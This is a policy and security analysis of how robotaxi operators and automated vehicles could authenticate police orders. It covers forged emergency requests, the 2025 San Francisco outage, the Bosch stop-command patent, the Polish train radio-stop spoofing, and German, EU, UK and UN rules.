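Criminals have exploited a similar emergency procedure at technology companies by breaking into police email accounts and sending false data requests from them. American law lets a company give police a user's data without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given out users' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in response to forged requests in 2021. Discord, a chat service, told the journalist Brian Krebs that it had confirmed that one request came from a genuine police account, but later learned that someone had taken over the account. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were still sending such requests from compromised government accounts in the United States and abroad.

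Discord's check correctly confirmed that the address was genuine, but a genuine address shows only which account sent a message, not who was using it. If an intruder is using the account, a reply asking for confirmation goes to them, and a call to the number in the email's signature might too. The claimed emergency also gives staff a reason to skip further checks. A call to the dispatch centre on a stored number would probably have exposed these requests as fraudulent, unless the intruder had an accomplice there.

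A robotaxi operator can reopen an area after discovering that the request to close it was fraudulent, whereas those companies can't take back data they have released. But the operator may not be able to undo the harm from opening a car's doors to a robber.

Voice cloning also weakens the informal check of recognising a caller's voice. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described a system that could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording, and many police officers have spoken for longer than that in public videos. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Staff should therefore give no weight to a familiar voice or an authoritative manner. The caller's number isn't much more reliable. American phone companies now digitally sign the number on many calls, but an intruder with access to a police phone system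 would be calling from a genuine number.

A call-back still works against a cloned voice, because the impostor can't answer the dispatch centre's phone unless he has also diverted its calls.

### Authenticating an area message in two minutes

Two minutes is very little time to identify an unknown sender, so the operator should do most of the checking beforehand, ideally during the 30 business days for setting up an agency. The operator can verify the agency through its published switchboard, record its dispatch numbers and the limits of its territory, and give named staff members accounts that require a physical security key. The operator also needs to protect the set-up process, because someone with a hacked police email account could ask to start sending messages and would be enrolled if the operator simply replied with instructions.

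With that in place, the operator could handle a message like this:

| Time after receipt | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 seconds | Software checks the account, and whether the area is inside the agency's territory |
| 10 to 90 seconds | One person phones the dispatch centre while another prepares the order |
| By 110 seconds | Staff send the order to the fleet, unless the dispatcher has denied the request |
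| Afterwards | Staff keep trying to get confirmation, and cancel the order if the police disown it |

The third row means that the operator sometimes obeys a message it hasn't confirmed. This is reasonable for a small area. If avoiding a few streets for no reason causes 2 units of harm and driving into a real emergency causes 20, obeying does less expected harm whenever the chance that the message is real exceeds 2 / 22, or 9%. Tesla's plan has a useful default of closing the area within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of the given point for roughly an hour unless the caller specifies a duration.

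A message that closes a whole city is much closer to a fleet halt. An operator would want two officials to confirm it, but California's rule has no exception for large areas or unconfirmed messages. During set-up, the operator can ask agencies to agree to send any large closure from two accounts. If one arrives from a single account anyway, the operator can stop new trips into the area within the two minutes and direct the cars already there to leave by different routes.

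Digital signatures would make the first ten seconds more useful. In comments to federal regulators, the alerting equipment maker DAS (2026) discusses a similar proposal to require valid digital signatures on American public emergency alerts sent in a common internet format. It also discusses an identifier that would follow an alert across channels, which an operator could use to recognise that a phone call and a data message are about the same fire. Large closures would still need a call-back, because a signature doesn't protect against an intruder on the signing computer.

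### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the right choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company attributes delays during the outage to a backlog caused by a spike in these requests.

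The consequences became public at a city hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo said the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders. In one case the city waited almost an hour for a response, about 120 times the limit that took effect in July 2026.

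Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The software still contributed, since it generated the requests. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who treat each car as a separate case may find such a jam hard to clear, because they have to move the cars in the right order.

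The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car needs a rule for what to do when it can't reach anyone. It can take its turn at a dark traffic signal, but it should stay where it is if police have stopped it.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage* (2025) describes the update as a way to avoid overwhelming the remote staff. By the March hearing, the company had also given its hotline dispatchers more training and started sorting problems by urgency. It declined to say how many remote staff it had per car, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes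 are enough.

### How a queue gets out of control

Confirmation requests can pile up quickly. Suppose 20 people each take one minute on average to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary, standard queueing formulas give the first two rows below.

| Requests per minute | Share that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (normal evening) | 2% | 0.2 seconds |
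| 19 (very busy evening) | 76% | 45 seconds |
| 30 (power cut) | Nearly all | Grows by 30 seconds every minute |

In the last row, ten more requests arrive each minute than staff can answer. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 30 minutes to reach the front. If the rate then falls back to 12 a minute, staff reduce the backlog by eight a minute and need another 75 minutes to clear it. The average wait over the two and a quarter hours is 15 minutes. Almost nobody waits on a normal evening, so the operator could not have predicted this backlog from normal evenings.

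Doubling the staff to 40 would solve the problem, but on a normal evening they would be busy only 30% of the time. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the 30 requests a minute come from 40 dark junctions, and one answer applies to every car at a junction for ten minutes, only four requests a minute remain. But a wrong answer would then affect every car that passes the junction during that time.

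Police calls shouldn't share this queue, since the average wait exceeds California's 30-second limit even on the very busy evening. Suppose police make one call a minute and each takes three minutes, including the call-back, which keeps three people busy on average. With six people reserved for these calls, about 6% of callers would wait longer than 30 seconds, and with eight, fewer than 1% would. Police would call more often in a citywide emergency, so the operator should base the number of reserved staff on the call rate on a bad day.

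California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), the April draft of the state's testing rules, asked companies to describe what triggers a request for remote assistance and how long responses take. A reviewer should also ask how long responses take when a quarter of the fleet requests help within the same ten minutes, and for the results of a drill that measured this.

### When to ask a person

The main argument for human confirmation is that a person can have information the car doesn't. A dispatcher knows whether an incident is real, which the taxi's cameras can't detect. People are also better at handling unusual requests, such as an officer asking for the car to be moved forward so that a stretcher can get past.

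But a person who has only the car's camera images adds less, and at a dark junction may just approve what the car was already going to do. Each request for confirmation also takes up staff time and delays the traffic behind the car. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) presents the power cut as evidence of the limits of remote assistance, and reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to control how robotaxi companies use it.

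Staff can also be the weakest part of the system. An impostor could tell a tired employee that a child is dying in the back seat, a plea that has no effect on a signature check. An attacker could also overload staff by using voice software to make hundreds of calls at once, or wait for the next power cut and phone when they have stopped doing call-backs.

Human confirmation therefore makes most sense for requests that are rare and hard to undo, such as unlocking an occupied car, handing over the controls or closing a large area. For these requests, the software should block the action until someone calls the dispatcher back and records the answer. Staff need an override for emergencies they can see on the cameras, such as smoke or an unconscious passenger, and a supervisor should review every use. The car should make routine decisions without involving staff when it can do so safely, such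 as when taking its turn at a dark signal.

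## Designing an electronic stop command

Stopping a car through its remote operations centre takes time. California gives staff 30 seconds to answer the telephone, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 900 metres in that time. An electronic stop command, meaning a police stop request sent as data to the vehicle or its operator's servers, could arrive in a second or two. It could also carry a digital signature, which flashing lights can't. But anyone who forged or misused it could stop cars from a distance.

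### The Bosch protocol

Robert Bosch, the German car-parts company, filed a patent application for an electronic stop command in December 2015. Wendt and Chirkov (2017), in *Verfahren zum Identifizieren eines autonomen Kraftfahrzeugs* (a method for identifying an autonomous motor vehicle), point out that a self-driving car probably won't stop for the signal disc that German police hold out to drivers. Their alternative uses tokens, anonymous identifiers that usually expire. A central "trust centre" issues the tokens to vehicles, and only it can link a token to a particular car.

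Suppose an officer wants to stop a driverless taxi ahead of her patrol car.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Police car | Records the taxi's number plate, by eye or by camera, or picks up its token |
| 2 | Police car | Asks the trust centre for permission to stop the taxi, and identifies itself with a police token |
| 3 | Trust centre | Checks the request, then sends the taxi the police token, the permitted action and a time limit |
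| 4 | Trust centre | Sends the police car the taxi's token, the permitted action and an "action token" |
| 5 | Police car | Sends the command to the taxi with these tokens |
| 6 | Taxi | Checks the command against the information from the trust centre |
| 7 | Taxi | Stops and sends a confirmation |

The police token can combine the identities of the patrol car and the officer making the request. The officer also has to request a specific right, such as checking a vehicle's plate, stopping the vehicle or unlocking it, so permission to stop a taxi doesn't include permission to unlock its doors.

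The main strength of the design is that the taxi accepts a stop command only if the trust centre has separately sent it a matching permission. An impostor with a radio can send a fake command, but the taxi rejects it in step 6.

The police can also use the protocol to detect a false plate. Suppose three cars nearby display plates A, B and C, and the trust centre has no record linking C to any of the three tokens in the area. The police ask for the plates that match the three tokens and get A, B and X. The car displaying C must be the one registered as X. This works only if every car nearby has a token and no more than one has a false plate. The police also learn which tokens belong to the two innocent drivers, so officers could follow those cars' radio messages until the tokens expire.

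Wendt and Chirkov add that, in an emergency, the fire brigade could request a halt of all automated vehicles in the area. Although permissions expire, they also recommend an explicit cancellation command, which the trust centre would authorise in the same way as a stop.

The area-wide halt is the weakest part of the design. Cars that stop beside a burning building get in the way of fire engines, so it is usually better to order cars to leave the area or stay out of it, as California's area messages do. A halt makes sense mainly when moving is dangerous, for example when people are lying in the road.

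None of this describes a working system. The German patent office publishes applications after about 18 months, whether or not it has examined them, and publication doesn't show that anyone built the invention. The broadest claim covers only the request to the trust centre and its approval. The application leaves open several decisions that matter for safety, including who would run the trust centre, what cryptography would protect the tokens and where the car should stop.

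### The Polish train stops

Poland's railways had a remote stop command without the checks in steps 2 to 6. This "radio-stop" signal activates the emergency brakes of trains that receive it. Super Punch's *The “cyberattack” on Poland's railway "doesn't seem to have involved any cyber* (2023) quotes a Wired report in which a researcher explains that the radio system doesn't encrypt or authenticate these commands, so anyone with cheap radio equipment could imitate them.

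On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody used false signals to stop trains in Poland. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* reports that more than 20 trains stopped near Szczecin at about 23:30 and that traffic resumed at around 02:00. More false signals followed on other lines that weekend. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) puts the total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed in at least four regions. Another 25 trains stopped the following Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

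The motive was disputed. Some of the signals came with the Russian national anthem and parts of a speech by Vladimir Putin, and Polish intelligence services investigated possible sabotage. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that a leading cybersecurity website described a prank as more likely. Police arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer, and accused them of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning.

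There is some justification for designing a train to obey any stop signal. If a false stop causes 100 units of harm and ignoring a real warning causes a collision with 10,000 units of harm, then by the earlier formula the train should brake whenever the probability that the signal is genuine exceeds 1%. But the trains had no evidence for estimating that probability. Even after the first night, when everyone knew that somebody was forging the signal, trains had to keep obeying it. Authentication would have let them ignore the forgeries and still stop for real warnings.

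### Slowing stolen cars through a call centre

Carmakers have been able to slow stolen cars remotely since 2009, and these services rely more on people than on cryptography. The best known is General Motors' OnStar. According to a promotional description from PursuitResponse, the owner reports the theft to the police and then calls OnStar, where an adviser locates the car by satellite positioning and passes the location to the police. On some models, the adviser can also prevent the engine from restarting once the thief turns it off.

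When officers can see the stolen car clearly, an OnStar adviser flashes its exterior lights so they can confirm it is the right one. The officers decide when the road is safe enough, and the adviser then sends a signal that gradually reduces engine power. The steering and brakes still work, so the thief can pull over. After the arrest, OnStar restores engine power when the police ask.

To misuse this service, an impostor would need a theft report that the police accept and someone who could convince the adviser that officers were following the car. GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* says that the company gives the car's location only to the police, not to the owner. That should make it harder for a violent husband to find his wife by reporting the family car stolen.

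Other carmakers offer similar services. According to Hyundai's *Bluelink (if equipped)*, the driver receives a warning before the car slows down. In Australia, only the police can ask the call centre to immobilise a car, according to Hyundai's *What is the stolen vehicle tracking and immobilisation*. For emergency data requests in the United States, Hyundai's *Law Enforcement Support* requires officers to send the form from an official email account. This is a weaker check, because criminals have hijacked such accounts to deceive technology companies, but the page also mentions "law enforcement verification", which could include a call-back.

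These services are slow and little used. *OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns* (2013) reports five to seven slowdowns a month, or 60 to 84 a year. PursuitResponse refers to tens of thousands of police pursuits a year in the United States. Even if there were only 20,000, OnStar would have ended fewer than one in 200. Because requests are rare, advisers can also give each one their full attention, which they couldn't do if police used the service for every traffic stop.

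Unlike a stolen car, a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel trying to escape, so the police can usually wait while it finds a good place to stop. The person inside may be an innocent passenger who can't steer or brake. Because the ADS controls the whole vehicle, it can follow an order to pull over, whereas OnStar only cuts the power and leaves the thief to steer and brake.

### Testing the design

The Bosch design blocks an outsider with a homemade radio. The table lists six harder cases and the control that would help most in each. Some of these controls are already in the patent application, and others would have to be added.

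| What goes wrong | Possible result | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a police credential | He stops one car after another | One car per command, an hourly limit, and a stopping place chosen by the car |
| Someone takes over the trust centre | He approves any command for any car | Approval by a second, separate organisation |
| Someone records a command and sends it again | The car stops twice, or in a worse place | Tokens that work once and expire within seconds |
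| An officer enters the wrong plate | The wrong car stops | The car flashes its lights first, and the officer confirms |
| An officer misuses a genuine credential | A car stops for private reasons | Approval by a dispatcher, and a log that the police can't edit |
| The car or the police lose their connection | The command or its cancellation doesn't arrive | A signed permit that the police car can deliver by radio |

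A thief who takes a patrol car would still need the officer's part of the police token, which the officer could protect with a physical key and a PIN. If the thief got those too, he could use a script to request a stop every five seconds and halt a fleet of 3,000 taxis in just over four hours. A limit of three stops an hour would reduce this to 24 cars in an eight-hour shift, although three cars can be enough to jam a motorway, as in the M25 simulation.

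The command should mean "pull over where safe", never "brake now". A car that chooses its own stopping place won't block a motorway lane or stop on a railway crossing. This is the most useful control because it still works when every check of the sender's identity fails. The drawback is that a real officer may have to follow the car for another kilometre.

An intruder who controls the trust centre can switch off any limits it enforces, so the operator's servers and the cars need limits of their own. For example, if more than five cars receive stop commands within a minute, the operator could hold back further commands until staff have called the police. This only works if the cars report each command to the operator before obeying it, which adds a second or so to the delay.

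Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Trust-based Decentralized Identity Management System for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a central authority for vehicle credentials as a single point of failure, because attackers can steal credentials from it or use it to issue false ones. They propose replacing it with a blockchain, a record that several organisations maintain together. In their simulations, this added less than 0.06 seconds of delay, but the share of radio messages that arrived fell by up to 29% on a motorway with 300 vehicles per kilometre. This loss matters because a stop command would be most urgent on a fast motorway.

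A blockchain also needs some authority to decide who counts as a police officer and enrol them. It would be simpler to keep the trust centre and require a second signature from a separately run organisation for any command that affects more than one car. An intruder would then have to break into both the trust centre and the other organisation to issue such a command.

An attacker could record a stop command and replay it later. In the Bosch design, the trust centre can issue a set of action tokens, each for exactly one command. If the taxi remembers which tokens it has used until they expire, it can reject a repeated command. This does not help if the taxi never received the original. An attacker could record the command while jamming the taxi's radio, then send it 50 seconds later, when the taxi is in a tunnel. A ten-second expiry prevents this. The police car should also sign the whole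 command, including the time and the taxi's identity, because an eavesdropper can copy a token sent on its own.

An officer who mistypes one character of a plate may send the stop command to another taxi in the same fleet. That taxi can catch most of these mistakes by checking how far away the police car is. Suppose 3,000 taxis are spread evenly over 300 square kilometres, and each accepts commands only from police within 300 metres. About three taxis would be in range of any police car, so a mistyped plate that matches a random taxi in the fleet would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching one of those three.

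If the officer confuses two identical white taxis in the same queue, the distance check doesn't help, but flashing lights like OnStar's do. The taxi would flash its lights when it receives the command and pull over once the officer confirms it is the right one, which adds a few seconds. If there is no time for that, the taxi can start slowing down while it waits for the confirmation.

A genuine officer with a genuine credential passes every technical check, even when he misuses the command, for example to stop his former girlfriend's taxi. Suppose a country has 20,000 officers and one in 1,000, or 20 in total, would misuse it. If a randomly chosen dispatcher has to approve each stop, and one dispatcher in 1,000 would knowingly approve a bad one, a corrupt officer would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If officers can choose who approves their requests, all 20 may find someone willing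 to approve a bad stop. The two men arrested in Poland were accused of acting together.

Officers should have to give an incident number and a reason so that the dispatcher can recognise a bad request. Passengers should receive a reference number after the stop so they can complain about it. Officers have much more reason to use the command properly if they know that someone outside the police will read the log.

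**No network.** In step 3 the taxi needs a connection to the trust centre, which it may not have in a rural valley. The trust centre could instead sign a permit and send it to the police car, which would pass it to the taxi by short-range radio. The taxi could check the signature with a public key installed by its manufacturer. Only the police car would then need a connection. But because the taxi would no longer communicate directly with the trust centre, someone who stole the centre's signing key could forge permits without breaking into its servers. If neither car has a connection, the officer can still signal the taxi to stop with her lights and siren.

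A lost connection can also delay the taxi's release. The ten-second expiry should apply only to starting the stop, because a taxi that drove off ten seconds after stopping could hit the officer. Once stopped, the taxi should stay until the police cancel the stop. If no cancellation arrives within, for example, 20 minutes, it should contact staff. The cancellation should require as much proof of its source as the stop command, or a suspect's friend could send a false one. The dispatcher should also be able to cancel the stop, in case the officer is hurt or her radio fails.

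The stop command should not unlock the doors, even though the Bosch application allows for it. Unlocking needs much more proof than stopping, and the officer standing beside the car can ask the operator's staff to do it.

### European and American proposals

Before driverless taxis existed, European police already wanted a way to stop cars remotely. The Council of the European Union's *ENLETS Work programme 2014-2020* (2013) sets out the plans of ENLETS, a network of police technology specialists. One of its projects, "Remote Stopping Vehicles", was meant to address the danger from criminals who flee by car by developing a solution that could be a "build in standard" for all cars entering the European market. The project description calls for a "proportionate response" but includes nothing about how a car would verify a command.

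The civil-liberties group Statewatch publicised the plan in January 2014. In *System for stopping cars remotely*, van der Kammen (2014), a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether it was involved. Statewatch's *EU funding for network developing surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping tools* reports that the Commission later gave ENLETS €500,000 for its work in 2015, which still included remote stopping. There is no sign that the EU ever made such a device compulsory.

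In the United States, the research organisation RAND and the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) ran the July 2019 workshop mentioned earlier. The National Institute of Justice's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) summarises the results. The panel of police, industry and research representatives listed 33 needs and ranked 17 as top priorities, using a formula that combined each problem's importance with the chance of solving it.

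Several of the top needs are relevant to a stop command. Panellists wanted police to be able to tell whether a vehicle was driving itself, check its documents, and direct it securely or communicate their intentions to it. They called for research on a standard electronic way to do this, but their list doesn't include a design. They noted that electronic signalling could introduce a cybersecurity risk.

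As of December 2026, California's rules still don't give police a command that goes directly to an automated vehicle. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), area messages and requests to immobilise a car both go to the manufacturer or its remote staff. California DMV calls the area messages "electronic geofencing directives", which makes them the nearest official equivalent of an electronic stop command, but they don't tell a particular car to stop. It is less clear whether any police force elsewhere has a direct link to an operator's vehicles, since such an arrangement could be private.

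### Should the capability exist?

Some security specialists think nobody should build a remote stop for police, however good the protocol. Brian Contos, the chief security officer of Phosphorus Cybersecurity, told Lifewire that the wrong people would eventually gain control of the capability. He would not install it even as a disabled feature, because an attacker might switch it on. He compared the capability with the FBI's attempt to access encrypted iPhones, and argued that a backdoor can't be limited to one user. The security writer Bruce Schneier reacted more mildly when the OnStar service was announced, writing in *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely*, "I'm not sure this is a good idea".

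The security objection gets stronger as more devices can send stop commands. If each of the roughly 18,000 American police agencies had 20 such devices, there would be 360,000 in total. If thieves or corrupt officers misused one in 10,000 each year, there would be 36 cases annually. A designer can't assume that none of these devices will ever be lost.

The usual reply is that, with the controls above, someone holding a stolen device could make only a few cars pull over before somebody revoked it. The comparison with phones is also imperfect, because most stops are easier to undo than a data leak. This reply is adequate for single-car commands, but not for an area-wide halt or a stop that leaves a passenger alone with a robber.

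A second reply is that operators can already immobilise their own cars. Someone who breaks into an operator's servers may therefore be able to stop its cars even if the police have no command of their own. Removing remote stopping would also prevent staff from halting a car with faulty software. So for robotaxis, the practical question is who can trigger a stop and with what proof. The objection is stronger for privately owned cars, many of which can't yet be stopped remotely.

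Contos thinks police should be able to remotely control only city-owned vehicles without passengers, such as automated street sweepers and refuse lorries. For other vehicles, he suggests the methods police use now, including spike strips and boxing a car in. These methods can't be hacked, but they put officers and passengers at more risk than an authenticated order to pull over would.

The civil-liberties objection applies even if nobody steals a credential. In *Automated Seizures*, a 2019 essay on American law, Joh starts from the rule that the Fourth Amendment allows police to stop a car when they suspect the driver of breaking the law. She asks what happens to that rule when stops become remote and automated and police no longer have to pursue cars. Such stops were already being discussed as a desirable policing tool.

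A traffic stop now occupies at least one officer, who can make four an hour if each takes 15 minutes. Software that sends electronic stop commands to cars on a list of number plates could order hundreds in that time. A police force could stop everyone who had driven past a protest, or everyone with an unpaid fine, without assigning a patrol car. The legal standard for a stop may not prevent this. Christopher Collins, a civil rights lawyer, told Lifewire that police need only "reasonable suspicion" to stop a car and can almost always find some objective reason for it.

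The Bosch protocol wouldn't prevent unjustified stops either, because its trust centre checks whether an officer is allowed to stop cars but not whether she has grounds to stop a particular one. A system could require a written reason for each command and give courts access to the log. It could also refuse commands generated by software and accept only those from an officer within a few hundred metres. Each stop would then still take up an officer's time, which limits the number of stops today.

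Statewatch's *Police push ahead with remote vehicle stopping technology despite "Big Brother" concerns* reports a British poll from around 2014 in which nearly half of respondents thought that remote stopping could lead to a "Big Brother state" and that police could abuse it.

Some police fear the opposite problem, that they will rarely have a reason to stop automated cars. Wolfe (2017), a California Highway Patrol commander, argues in the master's thesis *Unstoppable* that these cars will seldom break traffic laws. Traffic stops are the most common face-to-face contact between American police and the public, and they sometimes uncover drugs, weapons or wanted people. With fewer stops, criminals could use driverless cars for smuggling with little risk of a search, and terrorists could use them as weapons. Wolfe wants police to work with automated-vehicle companies on these risks early.

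A remote stop would help against a vehicle used as a weapon if the attacker hasn't disabled the receiver. It would help much less against smuggling, because the officer's difficulty there is finding a legal ground for the stop. Pearl (2022), who expects criminals to use fully automated vehicles with a very low risk of detection, lists six possible responses. One would make users consent in advance to being stopped without suspicion. Combined with an electronic command, that rule would remove both the legal and practical limits on stops.

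Safety is the best argument for the capability. PursuitResponse cites nearly 360 deaths a year in American police pursuits. But most of the safety benefit would come from stopping human drivers who flee. A robotaxi doesn't flee on purpose, but it may fail to recognise the police, as the Waymo taxi did when a patrol car chased it through a construction zone. A command sent as data would have avoided that failure because the taxi wouldn't have had to interpret lights or shouting.

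Sending a data message also avoids the risk of being put on hold. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the San Francisco power cut and were put on hold during one of those calls, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The cars had already stopped that night, so the city would have needed a signed request to move them.

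The most defensible stop command for robotaxis is a signed request from the police dispatch centre to the operator's servers to pull over one named car. A large state would need a few hundred well-protected keys instead of one in every patrol car, and the operator could count the requests and look through the car's cameras. The order could still reach the car within seconds, because software can check the signature and forward the order while staff watch. A direct radio command to the car would save little time unless the car had lost its connection to the operator. Direct commands may become more useful if people start buying driverless cars with no remote operations centre, but their owners would also have the most reason to object.

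## What the law requires and how to test compliance

Laws on automated vehicles separately require the vehicle to obey the police and the manufacturer to protect the vehicle's communications against attack. A law could link these duties by requiring the vehicle to check that an order is genuine before acting on it. As of early December 2026, none of the German, EU, British, UN or Californian rules requires this check for orders from an officer at the roadside, so a manufacturer could meet both duties and still sell a taxi that opens its doors to anyone dressed as a police officer. The German rules come close to requiring the check for orders sent as data.

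### Germany

Germany has the most specific rules. Its *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV; Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area. Annex 1 requires these vehicles to recognise police officers' signs and directions and adjust their speed and path accordingly. They must also recognise emergency vehicles and respond with a suitable manoeuvre.

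Under the German road traffic code, police directions take precedence over traffic lights and signs. This applies only to real officers, but the annex gives no method for telling them from impostors. The manufacturer must document how the vehicle reacts to hand signals and to unclear behaviour by other road users, so an assessor can at least find out what the vehicle is supposed to do.

The annex is stricter about data. When the vehicle uses information from outside servers, sensors or phones, the manufacturer must ensure the integrity, authenticity and availability of the transmission. Radio links need encryption based on open, established standards, such as TLS 1.3. If German police began sending stop requests as data, these rules would probably require the vehicle to authenticate them. But because the rules apply only to the transmission, they don't cover staff who act on an impostor's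 phone call. California's rules don't cover this either.

The AFGBV also limits what staff can make the vehicle do. When a vehicle has stopped and can't continue, a "technical supervisor" in the remote operations centre can specify a manoeuvre to get it moving again. The ADS must validate the manoeuvre itself and reject it if it would endanger anyone in traffic. If an intruder took over the supervisor's account, the ADS would have to reject an order to drive a taxi into crossing traffic, but it could carry out an order to drive into an empty yard where the intruder's accomplices were waiting, because the driving itself would be safe.

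Responders must be able to switch off the autonomous functions after a crash, and the AFGBV requires that they always have up-to-date instructions for doing so. Here too, no rule requires the vehicle to identify the person switching them off first.

Another rule could help uncover forgeries after they happen. Before releasing a vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the condition and whether it was necessary, and document the result. If the stopped vehicle is endangering traffic, staff must remove it at once and investigate afterwards using the stored data.

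### UN Regulation No. 155 and the EU

UN Regulation No. 155 covers only the second duty. It requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to protect it against threats such as spoofed messages and Sybil attacks. It offers little protection against someone in a police costume who raises a hand to stop the vehicle, because that person isn't attacking its electronics. In September 2026, GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, approved a supplement that clarifies the regulation's scope, according to *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

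The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving an ADS, requires the ADS to detect and respond to "road safety officers and law enforcement agents" and to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in. A separate clause requires protection from unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation No. 155.

An assessor can still ask about impostors under two definitions in the EU regulation. Operational safety includes the absence of unreasonable risk from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by other road users, and the critical scenarios that the ADS must handle include miscommunication. A fake police officer arguably fits both, although the regulation doesn't mention one. The manufacturer must also describe how it protects the vehicle against simple unauthorised operation. This matters most for the doors, because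 if the vehicle's safety concept includes a remote operator, the operator must be able to open any powered door.

An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 removed the limit on the number of vehicles with automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). These vehicles park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres an hour and had been limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each type.

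*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) requires the manufacturer of a parking system that relies on information from outside the vehicle to ensure that this information is available, compatible and secure. The required tests include trying to start a trip when the car park's equipment supplies inappropriate information, interrupting the wireless link during a trip, and causing a critical fault in the equipment. In the first test, the system must not activate.

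These tests of bad information are useful, but none of them requires a forged message. The approval authority can ask for extra scenarios and sets the pass and fail criteria, so it could add a scenario in which a car-park message has an invalid signature. A similar test would be sensible for vehicles on public roads.

### Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel "safely and legally". Under the Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ignoring a police officer's order to stop would normally be an infraction, so the Act indirectly covers the duty to obey. It sets no standard for checking the officer's identity.

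Under older British law, the general duty to stop a vehicle applies when a constable in uniform or a traffic officer requires it. A designer therefore has some legal basis for giving weight to a uniform.

The government had planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, the ADS requirements in its permits for pilot services come from a draft of the UN regulation on automated driving. Applicants also submit a plan for managing incidents and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. An assessor could reasonably expect the incident plan to cover a call from someone who falsely claims to be police.

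### Is UN Regulation No. 185 in force?

UN Regulation No. 185 is the first UN regulation for approving automated driving systems in general. WP.29, the UN's vehicle standards forum, adopted the text at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month.

The UN regulation is not yet in force, and a formal notice issued on 30 July still describes it as a draft (United Nations, 2026). Countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement have six months from the date of the notice to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, which should be around 30 January 2027. Until then, no authority can grant an approval under it. A country can also give notice that it won't apply the regulation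 when it enters into force.

A wait of about seven months is normal. For example, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as the expected date for new regulations the forum adopted in March. Part of the confusion arises because "adopted" describes both the vote in June and the legal step that follows the objection period. UN working papers also refer to the text by its number, as if it were already in force.

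### What the UN texts contain about police instructions

Paragraph 6.1.2.11 of the regulation deals with instructions from "road safety agents", a term that includes police. A separate guidance document gives the details. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an April 2026 British proposal for that document, under which the ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to such instructions. The instructions could come by lights, siren, audio message, written sign or a message on a police car's light bar. Examples include orders to pull over, give way, move out of the way, avoid a particular road or not to overtake.

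Under the British proposal, the ADS doesn't have to respond itself. The manufacturer could rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the vehicle. If the vehicle has a "fallback user", a person on board who is ready to take over, the ADS could hand control to that person. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a rival proposal would make the ADS "always responsible" for responding as well as detecting, and would delete the examples of remote intervention. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would accept switching off the ADS so that someone else can comply with the order.

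The choice between these versions affects security. If the ADS has to respond by itself, an impostor must deceive its sensors. If remote staff may respond, an impostor can try to deceive them instead, but the staff can also phone the police. Letting the officer drive is the riskiest option, because anyone who passes as an officer gains control of the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the proposals don't mention checking that the agent is genuine.

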